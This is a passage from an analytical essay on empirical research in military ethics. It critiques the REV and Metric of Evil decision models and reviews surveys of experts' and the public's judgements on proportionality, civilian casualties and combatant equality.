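One detail counts in the model's favour. Reed and colleagues list the principles "in order of conjectured importance", and the fitted weights follow exactly that order. If they wrote the list before seeing the answers, luck would have produced such a match about one time in 24, so the order may reflect something real about how these experts lean. In that case, though, the calibration added nothing. The initial guess would have made the same six recommendations and scored the same 46.8 per cent. So would a rule with no moral content at all, "choose option B", because the researchers' own list of scenarios happens to put the more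 important violation first each time. (Respondents saw the options in random order, so they were not simply picking the second one.)

### Coding the inputs by hand

The model's recommendation depends on which principles each option violates. The researchers decided this themselves and gave respondents no chance to disagree. The table below uses the fitted weights to show how other reasonable readings of the border scenario would change the scores.

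| How someone might code the scenario | Ground assault | Air strike | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the researchers did | 1.00 | 0.25 | Air strike |
| Under the law of attack, where soldiers' deaths do not count | 1.00 | 0.00 | Air strike |
| With the air strike also unnecessary, because the assault would be enough | 1.00 | 0.90 | Air strike |
| Counting only intended harm to civilians as a violation | 0.00 | 0.25 | Ground assault |

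The first three readings give the same result, because nothing can outweigh a violation of civilian non-maleficence. The fourth gives the opposite result, because someone who holds that Green's soldiers may fight in the village as long as they don't aim at civilians will class the assault as permissible, and the model will then recommend it. Two officers who disagree about the scenario for this reason could each run the program and get a result that supports their own view.

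The formula allows for degrees of violation, since v can be a fraction. If the assault counts as a violation of 0.2, because the harm to civilians is foreseen but not intended, it scores 0.20 and narrowly beats the air strike. If it counts as 0.3, it loses. The size of the weights would then matter, but the survey provides no basis for choosing them, because its scenarios don't vary how serious a violation is.

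Reed and Jones had already raised this kind of objection to MedEthEx, a program that the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built to advise on medical dilemmas. MedEthEx starts from a user's judgement about which duties an action respects or violates. Reed and Jones point out that the user must first decide what counts as "autonomy" or "preventable harm" in the case at hand, and there is no formula for that. REV starts from the same kind of judgement.

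They connect the problem to a dilemma described by Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist who wrote two programs that help people think through ethical cases. A tool that gives ethical verdicts must oversimplify its inputs so that it can apply principles to them by calculation. If it avoids oversimplifying, it can point out what is relevant but must leave the verdict to its user. McLaren's programs leave the verdict to the user, while the Metric of Evil gives one. Its inputs are plain counts of deaths and destroyed buildings, but the simplification lay in deciding what to count, how to sort it and how much weight to give each item.

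REV moves more of this work to the person who enters the data. Reed himself called it "a simple model design with complex variables as inputs" in the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Reed earns first UAH modeling and simulation program doctorate* (2013). The addition is trivial, and a person has already done the hard part by reading four paragraphs about a border war and reducing them to a 1 and a 0.

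Tests of language models give some evidence that this step is a separate skill. Kilov and colleagues first gave six models 12 published dilemmas whose writers had already highlighted the morally important features. About 590 people then compared the models' answers with answers from members of the public. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public at identifying the relevant features, and none did significantly worse at any part of the task. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that buried the important features among irrelevant details. This time, three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying the important features, and none did significantly better. The cases were everyday dilemmas rather than military ones, and newer models have long replaced those tested, so the result is little evidence of what current systems can do. But it does show that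 success on prepared cases may not carry over to unprepared ones. REV has handled only cases prepared in this way by the people who built it.

### Limits that the designers acknowledge

Reed and Jones acknowledge weaknesses in the Metric of Evil, many of which also apply to REV. Both models only compare actions, so neither can show a commander that both options are unacceptable. Reed and Jones reply that the tool is for people who must carry out one of the options. This is a fair answer during a battle, but it is weaker at the planning stage, for which they designed the tool, because planners usually still have time to look for a third option.

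The verdicts also depend on the people whose answers set the weights. Reed and Jones intended this, since the tool was meant to support American operations, and they suggest that others could recalibrate it to their own values. But recalibration assumes that a group's values are consistent enough to calibrate to. A model fitted to the 86 experts in the later survey represents the largest faction in each scenario, and the members of that faction may differ from one scenario to the next.

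Some participants in the first study struggled with its definition of evil. Reed and Jones reply that even a measure of something narrower, such as intentional harm, can help commanders who understand what it measures. REV replaces "evil" with "ethical violation". People may find that term easier to work with, but it is no more precise until someone defines what counts as a violation.

Neither model accounts for much context. Political circumstances and people's motives are hard to express as numbers, and Reed and Jones accept that users might have to weigh these factors themselves. Reed and colleagues add that the weights may need to change with the situation, since self-defence might matter more than justice in one case and less in another. They propose a separate set of weights for each class of scenario but expect the classes to be very difficult to define. Data would also be a problem,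 because six scenarios are barely enough to rank four principles once, and each new class would need its own scenarios.

REV has one advantage over the Metric, because its output can be explained. The Metric gives no reasons that could persuade a sceptical commander or help a trusting one check the result. REV favours the air strike because it ranks harm to civilians above disproportionate damage, and a commander can dispute that ranking or the coding. Reed and Jones observe that a robot would not need persuading, because it would simply carry out the result, and they say reliability becomes the more serious concern for that use.

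REV is more subjective than the revised Metric, because a phrase like "violates proportionality" leaves an analyst far more room for interpretation than a count of destroyed power stations. An early version of the Metric asked analysts to label each harm as necessary, consequential, selfish or malicious, so a biased analyst could excuse an action by choosing a milder label. The developers replaced these labels with counts and a simpler scale of intention, although they never defined the line between "major" and "minor" treaty violations. Reed and Jones suggest settling such terms through public surveys, as the psychiatrist Michael Welner proposed for deciding which crimes are "depraved". Reed and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate REV's weights to justify a questionable action. In the border scenario, an analyst could do so without altering the weights derived from the experts'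 answers, by changing one entry from 1 to 0.

The Metric's developers declined to call it suitable for practical use. Reed and Jones report from work on a decision tool for hospital nurses that users tend to read a simple red or green signal as a certainty, and they admit that they have no tested remedy. REV would encourage the same mistake, because it returns "air strike" whether 47 or 97 per cent of experts prefer the strike.

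## Do experts agree on how many civilian deaths an attack may cause?

The six-scenario survey asked people which of two options they preferred, so it could not show how far apart their views were. Statman and colleagues instead asked for the maximum number of civilian deaths that an attack on a military target could permissibly cause. They judge reliability by convergence, sensitivity to relevant facts and resistance to bias. The experts handled the question more sensibly than the public did, but their answers varied about as widely.

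### Two targets in one war

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) print both scenarios in full in *על הקושי לקבוע מהי פגיעה מידתית באזרחים בעת לחימה*, a Hebrew report on the study. Country B has invaded country A to annex a large region, on a claim with no basis in fact. After two weeks, both sides have lost soldiers and civilians, and A has slowed the invasion but not driven it back. Respondents are told to assume that A is morally justified in fighting, whereas in the border dispute they had to guess whose cause was just.

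In one scenario, A has damaged B's air defences and can now bomb the headquarters of B's general staff. Bombing it would have considerable strategic value because it would weaken B's ability to run the war. In the other scenario, A wants to bomb a relatively small air base. B has two other bases but makes significant use of this one, so the attack would have tactical value because it would reduce air raids in the area. Both targets are next to densely populated areas, and the chance to attack will probably be gone by tomorrow. Nobody can predict how much either attack would contribute to victory or how many lives it would save on A's side.

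The 289 academics had all published on the law or ethics of war. Almost half worked in philosophy and almost half in law, with some overlap, and 70 per cent considered themselves qualified to serve on an official inquiry. The 234 officers, from the US and Israeli armed forces, had served for 17 years on average, and 62 per cent had combat experience. The 960 members of the public were a roughly representative sample of Americans.

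Everyone read both scenarios and first said whether each target was legitimate, leaving aside any harm to civilians. About 91 per cent of the academics, 97 per cent of the officers and 74 per cent of the public accepted the headquarters, and slightly fewer in each group accepted the air base. Only those who accepted a target answered the question about civilian deaths. They could say that the attack was permissible only if it put no civilian lives at risk, that it was permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or that it was permissible up to a number they named. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. The researchers asked them to ignore injuries and damage to infrastructure.

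The scenarios came in three versions. One described a future attack and gave no death toll, another added an army estimate of about 30 civilian deaths, and the last described a past attack that had killed 30 civilians. Half of the respondents read about the headquarters first, and the other half read about the air base first.

Statman and colleagues expected people who understood proportionality to avoid the two extreme answers, no deaths and almost any number, because the principle permits some civilian deaths for a valuable target but not any number. The academics and officers mostly did avoid them, but the public divided roughly evenly between those two answers and a limited number. The study's report shows these shares in a chart without giving the percentages.

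Only 82 of the 289 academics, 123 of the 234 officers and 234 of the 960 members of the public named a limit for at least one target. The others rejected the targets, chose an extreme or gave no usable answer. The published figures don't show how many academics named no limit because they thought the question had no answer, which would matter a great deal for interpreting the other results.

### Convergence

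The table shows the limits that people named. The last two columns are own arithmetic from the published quartiles.

| Target and group | People who named a limit | Median | Middle half of answers | Width of middle half ÷ median | Upper quartile ÷ lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: academics | 66 | 125 | 50–500 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Headquarters: officers | 99 | 50 | 30–200 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
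| Headquarters: public | 196 | 47.5 | 10–100 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Air base: academics | 69 | 50 | 15–100 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Air base: officers | 99 | 50 | 20–100 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Air base: public | 160 | 40 | 12–100 | 2.2 | 8.3 |

Statman and colleagues proposed calling a group's judgements reliable if the middle half of its answers spanned no more than the median. This test is lenient, because a group with a median of 100 would pass with quartiles of 50 and 150, even though a quarter of its members would allow at least three times as many deaths as another quarter. No group passed for either target. Even the middle fifth of the academics' limits for the headquarters spanned 100 deaths, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019).

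Different statistics make different groups look most divided. Relative to the median, the public's limits for the headquarters were less spread out than those of either expert group. But when we divide the upper quartile by the lower one, the officers agreed best on both targets, and the academics agreed no better than the public on the headquarters. The second comparison is probably fairer, because people tend to judge large quantities in proportion, so the step from 10 deaths to 20 seems larger than the step from 510 to 520. A group that names higher limits will therefore usually have a wider spread, even if its members disagree no more than others.

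The table leaves out everyone who answered "none" or "almost any number", so it understates the disagreement. It also doesn't show how extreme some answers were. The officers' average limit for the small air base was 30,888 deaths, compared with a median of 50. A single answer of 3 million would produce almost exactly the published average and standard deviation. An officer who gave that answer may have meant "any number", or may not have taken the question seriously.

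Despite the wide spread in their limits, most experts would agree about some attacks. Of the academics who named a limit for the headquarters, at least three-quarters would permit an attack expected to kill 10 civilians, and at least three-quarters would forbid one expected to kill 1,000. They would disagree more about attacks between these extremes. At about 125 expected deaths, half would permit the attack and half would not, so two academics picked at random would agree only about half the time. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan say that most real attacks fall in this middle range, but they give no figures.

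### Sensitivity to the target's value

Whatever limit people choose, they should allow more deaths for a more valuable target. The researchers divided each person's limit for the headquarters by their limit for the air base. The average ratio was significantly above 1 among the academics and officers, but not among the public.

An average of ratios makes people look slightly more sensitive than they are. If one person names 100 deaths for the headquarters and 50 for the base, and another names 50 and 100, their ratios are 2 and 0.5. The average is 1.25, although the two of them together show no preference for either target. But the result doesn't depend on this measure alone, because Statman and colleagues also used a Cox model, which statisticians normally apply to survival times. With the death toll in place of time, the model estimates how likely people are to reach their limit at each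 further death. A ratio below 1 means that people tolerate more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. The ratio was 0.47 among the academics and 0.65 among the officers, both clearly below 1. It was 0.88 among the public, a difference that chance could explain.

People can pass this test and still disagree widely, because it compares each person's answers with one another and not with anyone else's. Suppose that the number of deaths a person permits is

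permitted deaths = coefficient × military value

where the coefficient is the number of civilian deaths that the person would accept for one unit of military value. Imagine three experts who all think the headquarters is worth twice as much as the air base. One allows 10 deaths for the base and 20 for the headquarters, another 50 and 100, and the last 500 and 1,000. Each of them doubles the limit, as the principle requires, but their limits for either target differ by a factor of 50. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, says of the coefficient that "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". He and his colleagues had hoped that experts would supply it.

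An earlier experiment, which the Israel Democracy Institute also summarises, shows the same pattern. Legal experts judged whether a plan for a targeted killing was proportionate. About 91 per cent of those with hawkish views thought it was, compared with 78 per cent of centrists and 52 per cent of doves. The experts' judgements also depended on the importance of the goal and the extent of the harm to rights, and there was no sign that these factors affected hawks and doves differently.

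Each limit combines a coefficient with an estimate of the target's value, so the spread could come from either. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an emeritus law professor whose reply appears in the Hebrew report, thinks that both contribute, along with the vagueness of the rule itself. He also points out that moral views range from objecting to any killing of civilians to accepting any number of deaths if the military advantage is large enough.

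### Resistance to bias

The order of the scenarios, the mention of 30 deaths and the timing of the attack should not affect anyone's limit on civilian deaths. Statman and colleagues conclude that these factors affected the academics about as much as the public, and that the officers resisted them.

The evidence for bias is weak. The researchers tested three possible biases in each of three groups, and only two of the nine results were significant, even at the lenient 10 per cent level. We would expect about one such result by chance alone. The two significant results were that academics named higher limits if they had read about the headquarters first, and that the public named higher limits for an attack that had already happened. Both groups tended to name lower limits after seeing the figure of 30, but neither effect was significant.

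The results also do not show that officers are unaffected by the number 30. Its estimated effect on them is close to zero, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be as large as the one estimated for academics. Professional experience may plausibly help, since van Aaken found in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* that the wording of a case had very little effect on judges who applied the constitutional version of proportionality. But judges weigh rights against public interests under a structured legal test, and the same judges were still susceptible to other biases in decisions that did not involve proportionality.

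### Americans and others

Within the expert groups, answers differed most clearly by nationality. Philosophers, lawyers and political scientists gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. But American experts named higher limits than other experts and disagreed more among themselves. For the headquarters, the middle half of American academics' limits spanned 935 deaths, compared with 115 for other academics. The same range was 950 deaths for American officers and 83 for Israeli officers.

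The published ratios of width to median imply that the median limit for the headquarters was about 175 deaths among American officers and below about 72 among Israeli officers. In the Cox model, which covers both targets, the ratio for American compared with Israeli officers was 0.24. This means that, among officers who had not yet reached their limit at a given death toll, Americans were about a quarter as likely as Israelis to reach it at the next death. The corresponding ratio for academics was 0.40. These differences are too large to attribute to chance.

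The cause of these differences is much less clear. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest that national or organisational culture explains them, because officers in both countries learn the same rule. Respondents may also have imagined different wars. An American officer might picture a large conventional war with millions of lives at stake, while an Israeli officer might think of fighting close to home, where civilian deaths have brought intense criticism. Israeli officers may also have been more careful about what they told researchers.

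In the Israel Democracy Institute's article, Statman says that Israeli officers are "far less tolerant of civilian casualties than their international counterparts". The study compared them only with Americans. It also used a questionnaire, so it is not evidence about how either army fights. The groups were small too. If the 99 officers who named a limit were split between the two countries in the same proportion as the full sample, about 52 were American and 47 Israeli.

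Separating the experts by nationality did not produce agreement within the groups either. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with the middle half of their answers for the headquarters spanning 1.15 times their median. American officers were furthest from agreement, at 5.43 times their median.

### What a questionnaire can show

Experts disagreed widely about both scenarios, even though the targets were fairly ordinary and one side was plainly the aggressor. But two scenarios from one imaginary war are not enough to establish how often experts disagree about real attacks. Agreement might be harder to reach in other wars. Kremnitzer argues that in a fight against terrorism, a planner should also consider how soon the other side could recover, whether the attack would provoke revenge and how it would affect the state's legitimacy. Each of these gives people another reason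 to disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

A more serious objection is that respondents had no agreed scale for military advantage. The researchers told them that the headquarters had "considerable strategic value" but not what destroying it would achieve, so part of the spread must reflect different forecasts of the effect, as with any question that asks for a maximum number of deaths. Real commanders have no such scale either. Gisel quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and found proportionality hard to apply because it requires comparing "unlike quantities and values". But a real commander would usually know much more about what the headquarters did.

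Kremnitzer suggests expressing military advantage in lives saved wherever possible, so that both sides of the comparison are in the same unit. He also suggests asking how many deaths among our own civilians we would think acceptable if the enemy attacked us for a similar advantage. These proposals are sensible, but counting lives would still leave disagreements over how much weight to give each group's lives. Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, describe three positions on a state's duty to protect its own soldiers. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin put soldiers' lives ahead of those of foreign civilians, Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer almost always put the civilians first, and David Luban gives soldiers' lives some value but would generally protect the civilians. Two officers who agree that an attack would save 100 soldiers could therefore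 permit very different numbers of civilian deaths.

The survey also asked individuals to decide alone, whereas a military staff can collect intelligence, compare weapons and delay an attack. Statman and colleagues tried to set these matters aside by stating that the same advantage could not be gained in a less harmful way. But in the scenarios they print, they write only that A cannot attack without possible harm to civilians nearby. A respondent could reasonably wonder whether a smaller bomb would work, and might name a low limit to make the planners look for one.

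Studying decisions that commanders actually made would be better, but it is difficult. *The Proportionality Principle in Operation*, an Israel Law Review article on the limits of empirical research and the need for transparency, describes the principle as "notoriously obscure in application" and so rarely enforced that its force as a legal standard is open to question. One obstacle, mentioned in Gisel's report, is that armed forces do not publish what a commander knew at the time. Without that information, researchers can count the dead but cannot compare the decision with the advantage the commander expected. A questionnaire avoids this problem by giving everyone the same facts, but those facts are very sparse.

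### Judging the decision instead of the number

Many lawyers would say that the law does not require an agreed number. The test is how a reasonable commander would assess the harm and the military advantage with the information reasonably available at the time. Twelve states, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, made declarations about relying on such information when they ratified Additional Protocol I. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, from JINSA, an American advocacy group on security policy, applies the same reasoning to outside critics, who usually know how many people died but not what advantage the commander expected.

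This standard can work without a single correct answer, because two reasonable commanders may set different limits. But to apply it, we still need some idea of how far they may differ. If we counted the middle half of the officers' answers as reasonable, a commander could defend any limit for the headquarters between 30 and 200 deaths. That would rule out the most extreme answers but leave civilians near the headquarters with very uncertain protection.

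The experts in Gisel's report met to discuss the concepts behind such judgements, including what counts as military advantage and which kinds of harm matter. In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, part of the background to their discussion, the Red Cross accepts that there may be reason to hesitate, and says that the interests of the civilian population should then prevail. If an attack counted as doubtful whenever a quarter of officers would reject it, the limit for the headquarters would fall to about 30. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan see the appeal of such caution, but point out that holding back can also lead to deaths, including among a state's own civilians. They suggest that states might hold back in doubtful cases when their survival is not at stake, and otherwise follow their best judgement.

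In his reply to the study, Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, argues that the drafters deliberately left "excessive" vague, and that the principle protects civilians mainly by requiring care. Commanders must gather the information about nearby civilians that a reasonable commander would, plan the attack to reduce harm, and warn civilians unless a warning would undermine the operation. As far as time allows, whoever in the military knows most about the danger to civilians should decide. If civilians are harmed, the army must check whether it met these duties, and investigate openly and quickly if it did not. Cohen observes that in the few cases where international criminal courts have convicted someone of a disproportionate attack, the attackers had also failed to take all precautions. He says no court has convicted anyone merely because the number of deaths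 was excessive.

The duties Cohen describes have a practical advantage, because a reviewer can check whether an officer looked at recent surveillance images without knowing whether the officer's limit was 30 deaths or 200. They would probably also save lives, since an army that searches for a less harmful attack will sometimes find one. But the court record is weaker evidence for Cohen's reading of the law than it seems. If judges cannot agree on what is excessive, they will avoid convicting on that ground alone, whatever the law's drafters intended.

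Following careful procedures doesn't answer the study's question either. Suppose the staff has gathered all the intelligence it can, chosen the smallest suitable weapon and warned the residents, but still expects 120 deaths at the headquarters. The commander must decide whether 120 is too many. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan accept that experts cannot reliably answer this, but they would keep the proportionality principle because it forbids plainly excessive attacks and makes soldiers under threat stop to consider civilians. They expect the requirement of necessity to provide much of the remaining protection, but say researchers still need to test whether experts apply it more reliably than proportionality. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article on the study, looks to virtue ethics for another way to think about how many deaths are too many.

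They also think courts should only rarely convict soldiers of disproportionate attacks. The Statute of the International Criminal Court already limits convictions by making an attack a war crime only if the expected harm is "clearly excessive" and the attacker knows it. Judges can apply that threshold to extreme cases without agreeing on exactly when harm becomes excessive.

An army could also choose a number itself and require a more senior officer to approve any strike expected to kill more civilians than that. With a cut-off of 30, officers whose own limits were 30 and 200 would refer the same strikes upwards, which would make their conduct more consistent without changing their opinions. The senior officer would still have to judge whether the deaths were excessive, which a fixed number cannot settle because the law compares the deaths with the advantage expected from each attack. If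 the army treated 30 as the limit for both the headquarters and the air base, it would also ignore the distinction that most clearly set the experts apart from the public.

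## Does the public judge soldiers and civilians in war as philosophers do?

Neither theory of just war describes the public's judgements well. Americans tend to judge soldiers more harshly for fighting for an unjust cause, as revisionists do. But when they choose between attacks, they try to avoid civilian deaths whether or not the cause is just, which is closer to the traditional theory. Many would also accept attacks that both theories forbid.

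### Are soldiers on both sides equal?

On the traditional theory, two soldiers who fight in the same way deserve the same moral judgement, even if one is defending a country and the other is invading it. In *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* (2019), Sagan and Valentino tested whether Americans agree. Each respondent read a mock news story in which soldiers from an invented country, Eastland, attack a military base in Westria, kill 500 enemy soldiers and take thousands prisoner. In two versions, Eastland starts the war without provocation, with volunteers in one and reluctant conscripts in the other. In a third, it counter-attacks after Westria seizes its territory and oil fields. The last two add a massacre of 48 women and children, once in a war of aggression and once in a war of defence.

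Respondents judged the aggressor's soldiers as less ethical than the defender's, although both fought the same way. More than two-thirds also rejected the usual argument for judging both sides' soldiers as moral equals, denying that Eastland's soldiers, when they were the aggressors, were justified in killing troops who would otherwise have killed them.

Respondents also seemed to excuse a great deal when the cause was just. After the massacre, 43 per cent preferred no punishment for the defender's soldiers, compared with 18.5 per cent for the aggressor's. The article's abstract puts the first figure at half. No revisionist would go this far, because the women and children were not responsible for any threat. Sagan says in Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers* that he had thought Americans were this forgiving only of their own military. The sample was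 750 people, so each version had about 150 readers if the researchers divided them evenly. A gap of almost 25 points between groups of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The meaning of the gap is less clear. Respondents were asked whether Westria would be justified in seeking prison terms or executions for the soldiers who attacked its base. In the defensive version, Westria is the aggressor, so some respondents may have thought that it had no right to put anyone on trial, or that attacking the base was no crime, without thinking that the massacre should go unpunished.

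In *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War*, McMahan welcomes the public's apparent sympathy for revisionism but finds the public's version too harsh. Many respondents would punish soldiers simply for fighting in an unjust war. Revisionists say that such soldiers act wrongly, but excuse many of them because the state forced them to fight, lied to them or recruited them very young. Fewer than half of respondents agreed that volunteers are more accountable than conscripts for fighting in a war of aggression. McMahan finds this curious, since criminal law accepts duress as an excuse.

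He also corrects one of Sagan and Valentino's inferences. Slightly more respondents said the aggressor's conscripts had acted unethically than said so of its volunteers, and the researchers inferred that duress made no difference. But only someone who has done wrong needs an excuse, so a respondent can consistently call the conscripts' conduct wrong and think them less to blame. The answers on punishment fit this reading better, since only about half as many respondents would execute conscripts as would execute volunteers.

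Some answers fit no theory of just war. One respondent in eight thought Eastland was justified in launching an unprovoked war, and the share rose to one in seven when its troops also massacred civilians. In a follow-up survey, almost three-quarters agreed that ethics "just don't apply" in war, although people in the first survey had readily given ethical verdicts. Some respondents denied that a soldier defending his country may kill an enemy even to save his own life. Taken literally, that makes them pacifists, but McMahan doubts the country has nearly that many pacifists. He concludes that much of the public is deeply confused.

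The wording may account for some of this confusion. The question about self-defence asked whether the soldiers were justified *because* the enemy would otherwise have killed them. A respondent who is not a pacifist might disagree because they think defending the country was the real justification. Someone can also think a war justified and still hesitate to call the killing in it "ethical". Carelessness may explain other answers, since 16 per cent of respondents failed a basic question about the story at the first attempt and had to reread it.

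Two other replies in the same symposium question how far the result generalises. *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019) suggests that people might answer very differently if researchers asked them to think about reciprocity, for example in the treatment of prisoners. *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019) calls for a replication before anyone draws broad conclusions.

The psychologists Watkins and Goodwin describe a set of their experiments in Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality?* They first described the principle of combatant equality to Americans recruited online, and more than half endorsed it. They then asked about particular acts, such as shooting an enemy who is running away from a firefight. People found the same act much more defensible when a soldier on the just side did it. This held for most of the acts tested,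 including torturing a prisoner and risking civilian lives in a bombing campaign, and in several kinds of war, from self-defence to humanitarian intervention.

The difference disappeared for acts at either extreme. People condemned soldiers on both sides equally for defiling corpses or failing to report egregious war crimes, and they praised both equally for protecting enemy civilians or dying to save comrades. Watkins and Goodwin acknowledge that the seven-point scale may be partly responsible. If defiling a corpse gets the lowest score on the just side, it can't get a lower one on the unjust side. But the result gives some reason to doubt that people really see a massacre as less wrong when the defenders commit it.

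Michael Walzer defends equality partly by pointing out that soldiers on both sides have to obey orders. Watkins and Goodwin found that telling people a soldier was following orders made no difference. The gap between the two sides shrank when they told people that the soldiers on both sides thought their own country's war was wrong, had protested against it and were fighting as conscripts. Without that information, people had assumed that soldiers believed in their cause.

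This seems to conflict with Sagan and Valentino's result, in which reluctant conscripts were judged no more favourably than volunteers. But the gap could have narrowed because soldiers who oppose a war of aggression gain credit, or because soldiers who oppose a justified war of self-defence lose it. Sagan and Valentino described reluctant soldiers only on the aggressor's side, so they could not have detected a loss of credit on the defender's. If people do judge soldiers by what they believe, they are judging character. Revisionists instead ask whether a soldier is responsible for a wrongful threat, and a conscript who hates the war may still pose one.

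### May soldiers kill civilians?

Both theories usually forbid attacks on civilians, although revisionists make this depend on each person's responsibility for an unjust threat. Watkins and Laham, in *The principle of discrimination*, asked 300 Americans to judge scenarios in which a soldier or a civilian killed an enemy or was killed by one. People found it more permissible to kill soldiers than civilians, and more permissible for soldiers to kill than for civilians to. In a second study, one side was clearly just and the other unjust, but this did not appear to change the pattern. That favours the traditional theory, since a revisionist would say that soldiers defending a just cause are no more legitimate targets than civilians on their side. However, the second study had 229 participants and could have missed a small effect.

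Some philosophers would allow an army to harm civilians only in narrow cases, for instance as a side effect of a legitimate attack. Soldiers may lack the same protection because they accept a duty to risk their lives for others. *The Moral Permissibility of Killing in War* (2022), a Göttingen dissertation on judgements of killing, takes up this idea.

People are much less protective of civilians when protecting them makes a military strike less likely to succeed. In experiments summarised for OpenGlobalRights, Sagan and Valentino showed Americans news stories in August 2014 about a Taliban chemical weapons site in an Afghan village. A small air strike had a 45 per cent chance of destroying the site and would kill about 20 civilians, while a large one had a 90 per cent chance and would kill 500. Nearly two-thirds preferred the large strike even when they read that it would deliberately target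 civilian homes to warn other villages against supporting the Taliban. Support was no lower than when the deaths were a side effect.

Support for the large strike was higher when the villagers supported the Taliban politically than when they opposed it. Revisionists also think the victims' conduct matters, but few would say that people lose their right to life by holding a political opinion. The respondents may therefore simply have cared less about people they disliked.

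### What people weigh when they choose an attack

In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, Dill and Schubiger used a conjoint experiment to find out which features of an attack matter most to people. In August 2017, 3,000 American adults read that the United States had invaded an invented country, Esor, whose government harboured terrorists. One group read that the terrorists were about to launch a major attack on the United States, another that they posed no known threat, and a control group read nothing about a threat. Everyone then chose one option from each of five pairs of air attacks and five pairs of strategies for the whole war, and rated every option. The options' features varied randomly. The table shows how much a feature changed the chance that respondents would choose an option.

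| Feature | Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **Single attacks** | | |
| Target | Military commander instead of civilian government member | +7.5 |
| Target | Military power plant instead of civilian government member | +10.1 |
| Contribution to victory | Very high instead of low | +19.6 |
| Civilian deaths | 2,000–2,200 instead of 0–2 | −30.9 |
| Those civilians' contribution to the war | Vital instead of none | about 0 |
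| **Strategies for the war** | | |
| US military casualties | 200,000 instead of 200 | −32.5 |
| Foreign civilian casualties | 3,000,000 instead of 3,000 | about −20 |
| Enemy military casualties | 200,000 instead of 200 | about 0 |
| Chance of success | 80% instead of 40% | +12.9 |
| Yearly cost | 36% of GDP instead of 1% | −7.8 |

Dill and Schubiger derived two main predictions from revisionist theory. If the United States had a just cause, respondents should have been more willing to endanger civilians who made munitions for Esor than civilians who did nothing for the war. If it had no just cause, that difference should have disappeared and all civilian deaths should have counted more heavily. Neither prediction held consistently. When people rated attacks instead of choosing between them, a vital contribution to the war raised support by only about 2 per cent of the scale.

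The cause still mattered in other ways. People who read about an imminent attack rated their support for the invasion about 25 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that there was no known threat. They also gave higher ratings to individual attacks and strategies. The forced choices couldn't show this, because both options in a pair always belonged to the same war. So people disliked fighting without a good cause, but the cause made little difference to how they ranked their country's options once it was fighting.

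Dill and Schubiger conclude that respondents' preferences resemble the law of war more than revisionist morality, even though the survey never mentioned law. Few respondents could have been applying legal rules deliberately, since only 7 per cent claimed to know a lot about them and 22 per cent had never heard of them. Dill and Schubiger did not test traditional just war theory separately because they regard it as a mixture of morality and military practice, but the theory would give much the same answers as the law on these questions.

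This evidence against revisionism is inconclusive. A revisionist who thinks that people lose their right to life only through a high degree of responsibility would also protect most munitions workers. The near-zero average effect of civilians' contribution could also result from opposite reactions cancelling out.

Dill and Schubiger find no clear support for proportionality, but their experiment doesn't show that people reject it either. They tested whether civilian deaths reduced support less when an attack contributed more to victory, and found no such effect. But suppose that 200 deaths always lower support by 20 points and a crucial target always raises it by 20. The deaths have the same effect whatever the target, yet respondents will accept them for a crucial target and refuse them for a trivial one, as proportionality requires.

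Sagan and Valentino's 2014 experiments suggest that many people make such trade-offs. When the target was a meeting of Taliban leaders, support for a strike that would kill 200 civilians instead of 20 was over 20 per cent lower if the leaders were unimportant, though 44 per cent still preferred that strike. The lay sample in the Statman study was less sensitive to the target's value.

The strongest preference in the conjoint experiment was for protecting American soldiers. About 20,000 US casualties reduced support for a strategy as much as 3 million foreign civilian casualties did. Because people rarely respond to large numbers in proportion, this does not necessarily mean that respondents valued one American soldier as much as 150 foreign civilians. On average, each tenfold increase in casualties reduced support by about 11 points when the casualties were American soldiers and about 7 when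 they were foreign civilians, so on this measure the soldiers counted for only about one and a half times as much.

A more direct comparison from 2014 still shows a strong preference for protecting soldiers. Sagan and Valentino's respondents chose between shelling a village, which would kill 200 Afghan civilians, and sending in American troops, which would kill no civilians. When five American soldiers would die in the ground assault, only 50.5 per cent chose it, so about half preferred a plan that killed 40 civilians for every soldier saved. When 50 would die, nearly three-quarters chose the shelling.

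### Differences within the public

Some people reject the distinction between soldiers and civilians altogether. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch measured belief in total war, the view that a whole enemy nation is a legitimate target. They asked people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "In war, everything and anything is fair game."

In a 2022 experiment, 579 Americans judged whether a US pilot in Iraq should bomb a farmhouse that contained an Islamic State (ISIS) operative and a reporter. The reporter was either Iraqi or Swedish and wrote either for or against ISIS. Believers in total war were more willing than other respondents to bomb in every case. The reporter's nationality made no difference to them, although the researchers had expected them to spare an innocent Swede more often than an innocent Iraqi because Sweden was not an enemy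 nation. These believers did not think that an innocent reporter deserved to die, but they accepted the death in order to kill the operative.

Accepting an unintended death does not by itself conflict with either theory, because both can permit one if the target is important enough. The questionnaire is better evidence of a conflict, since neither theory would normally allow an army to bomb cities for strategic advantage.

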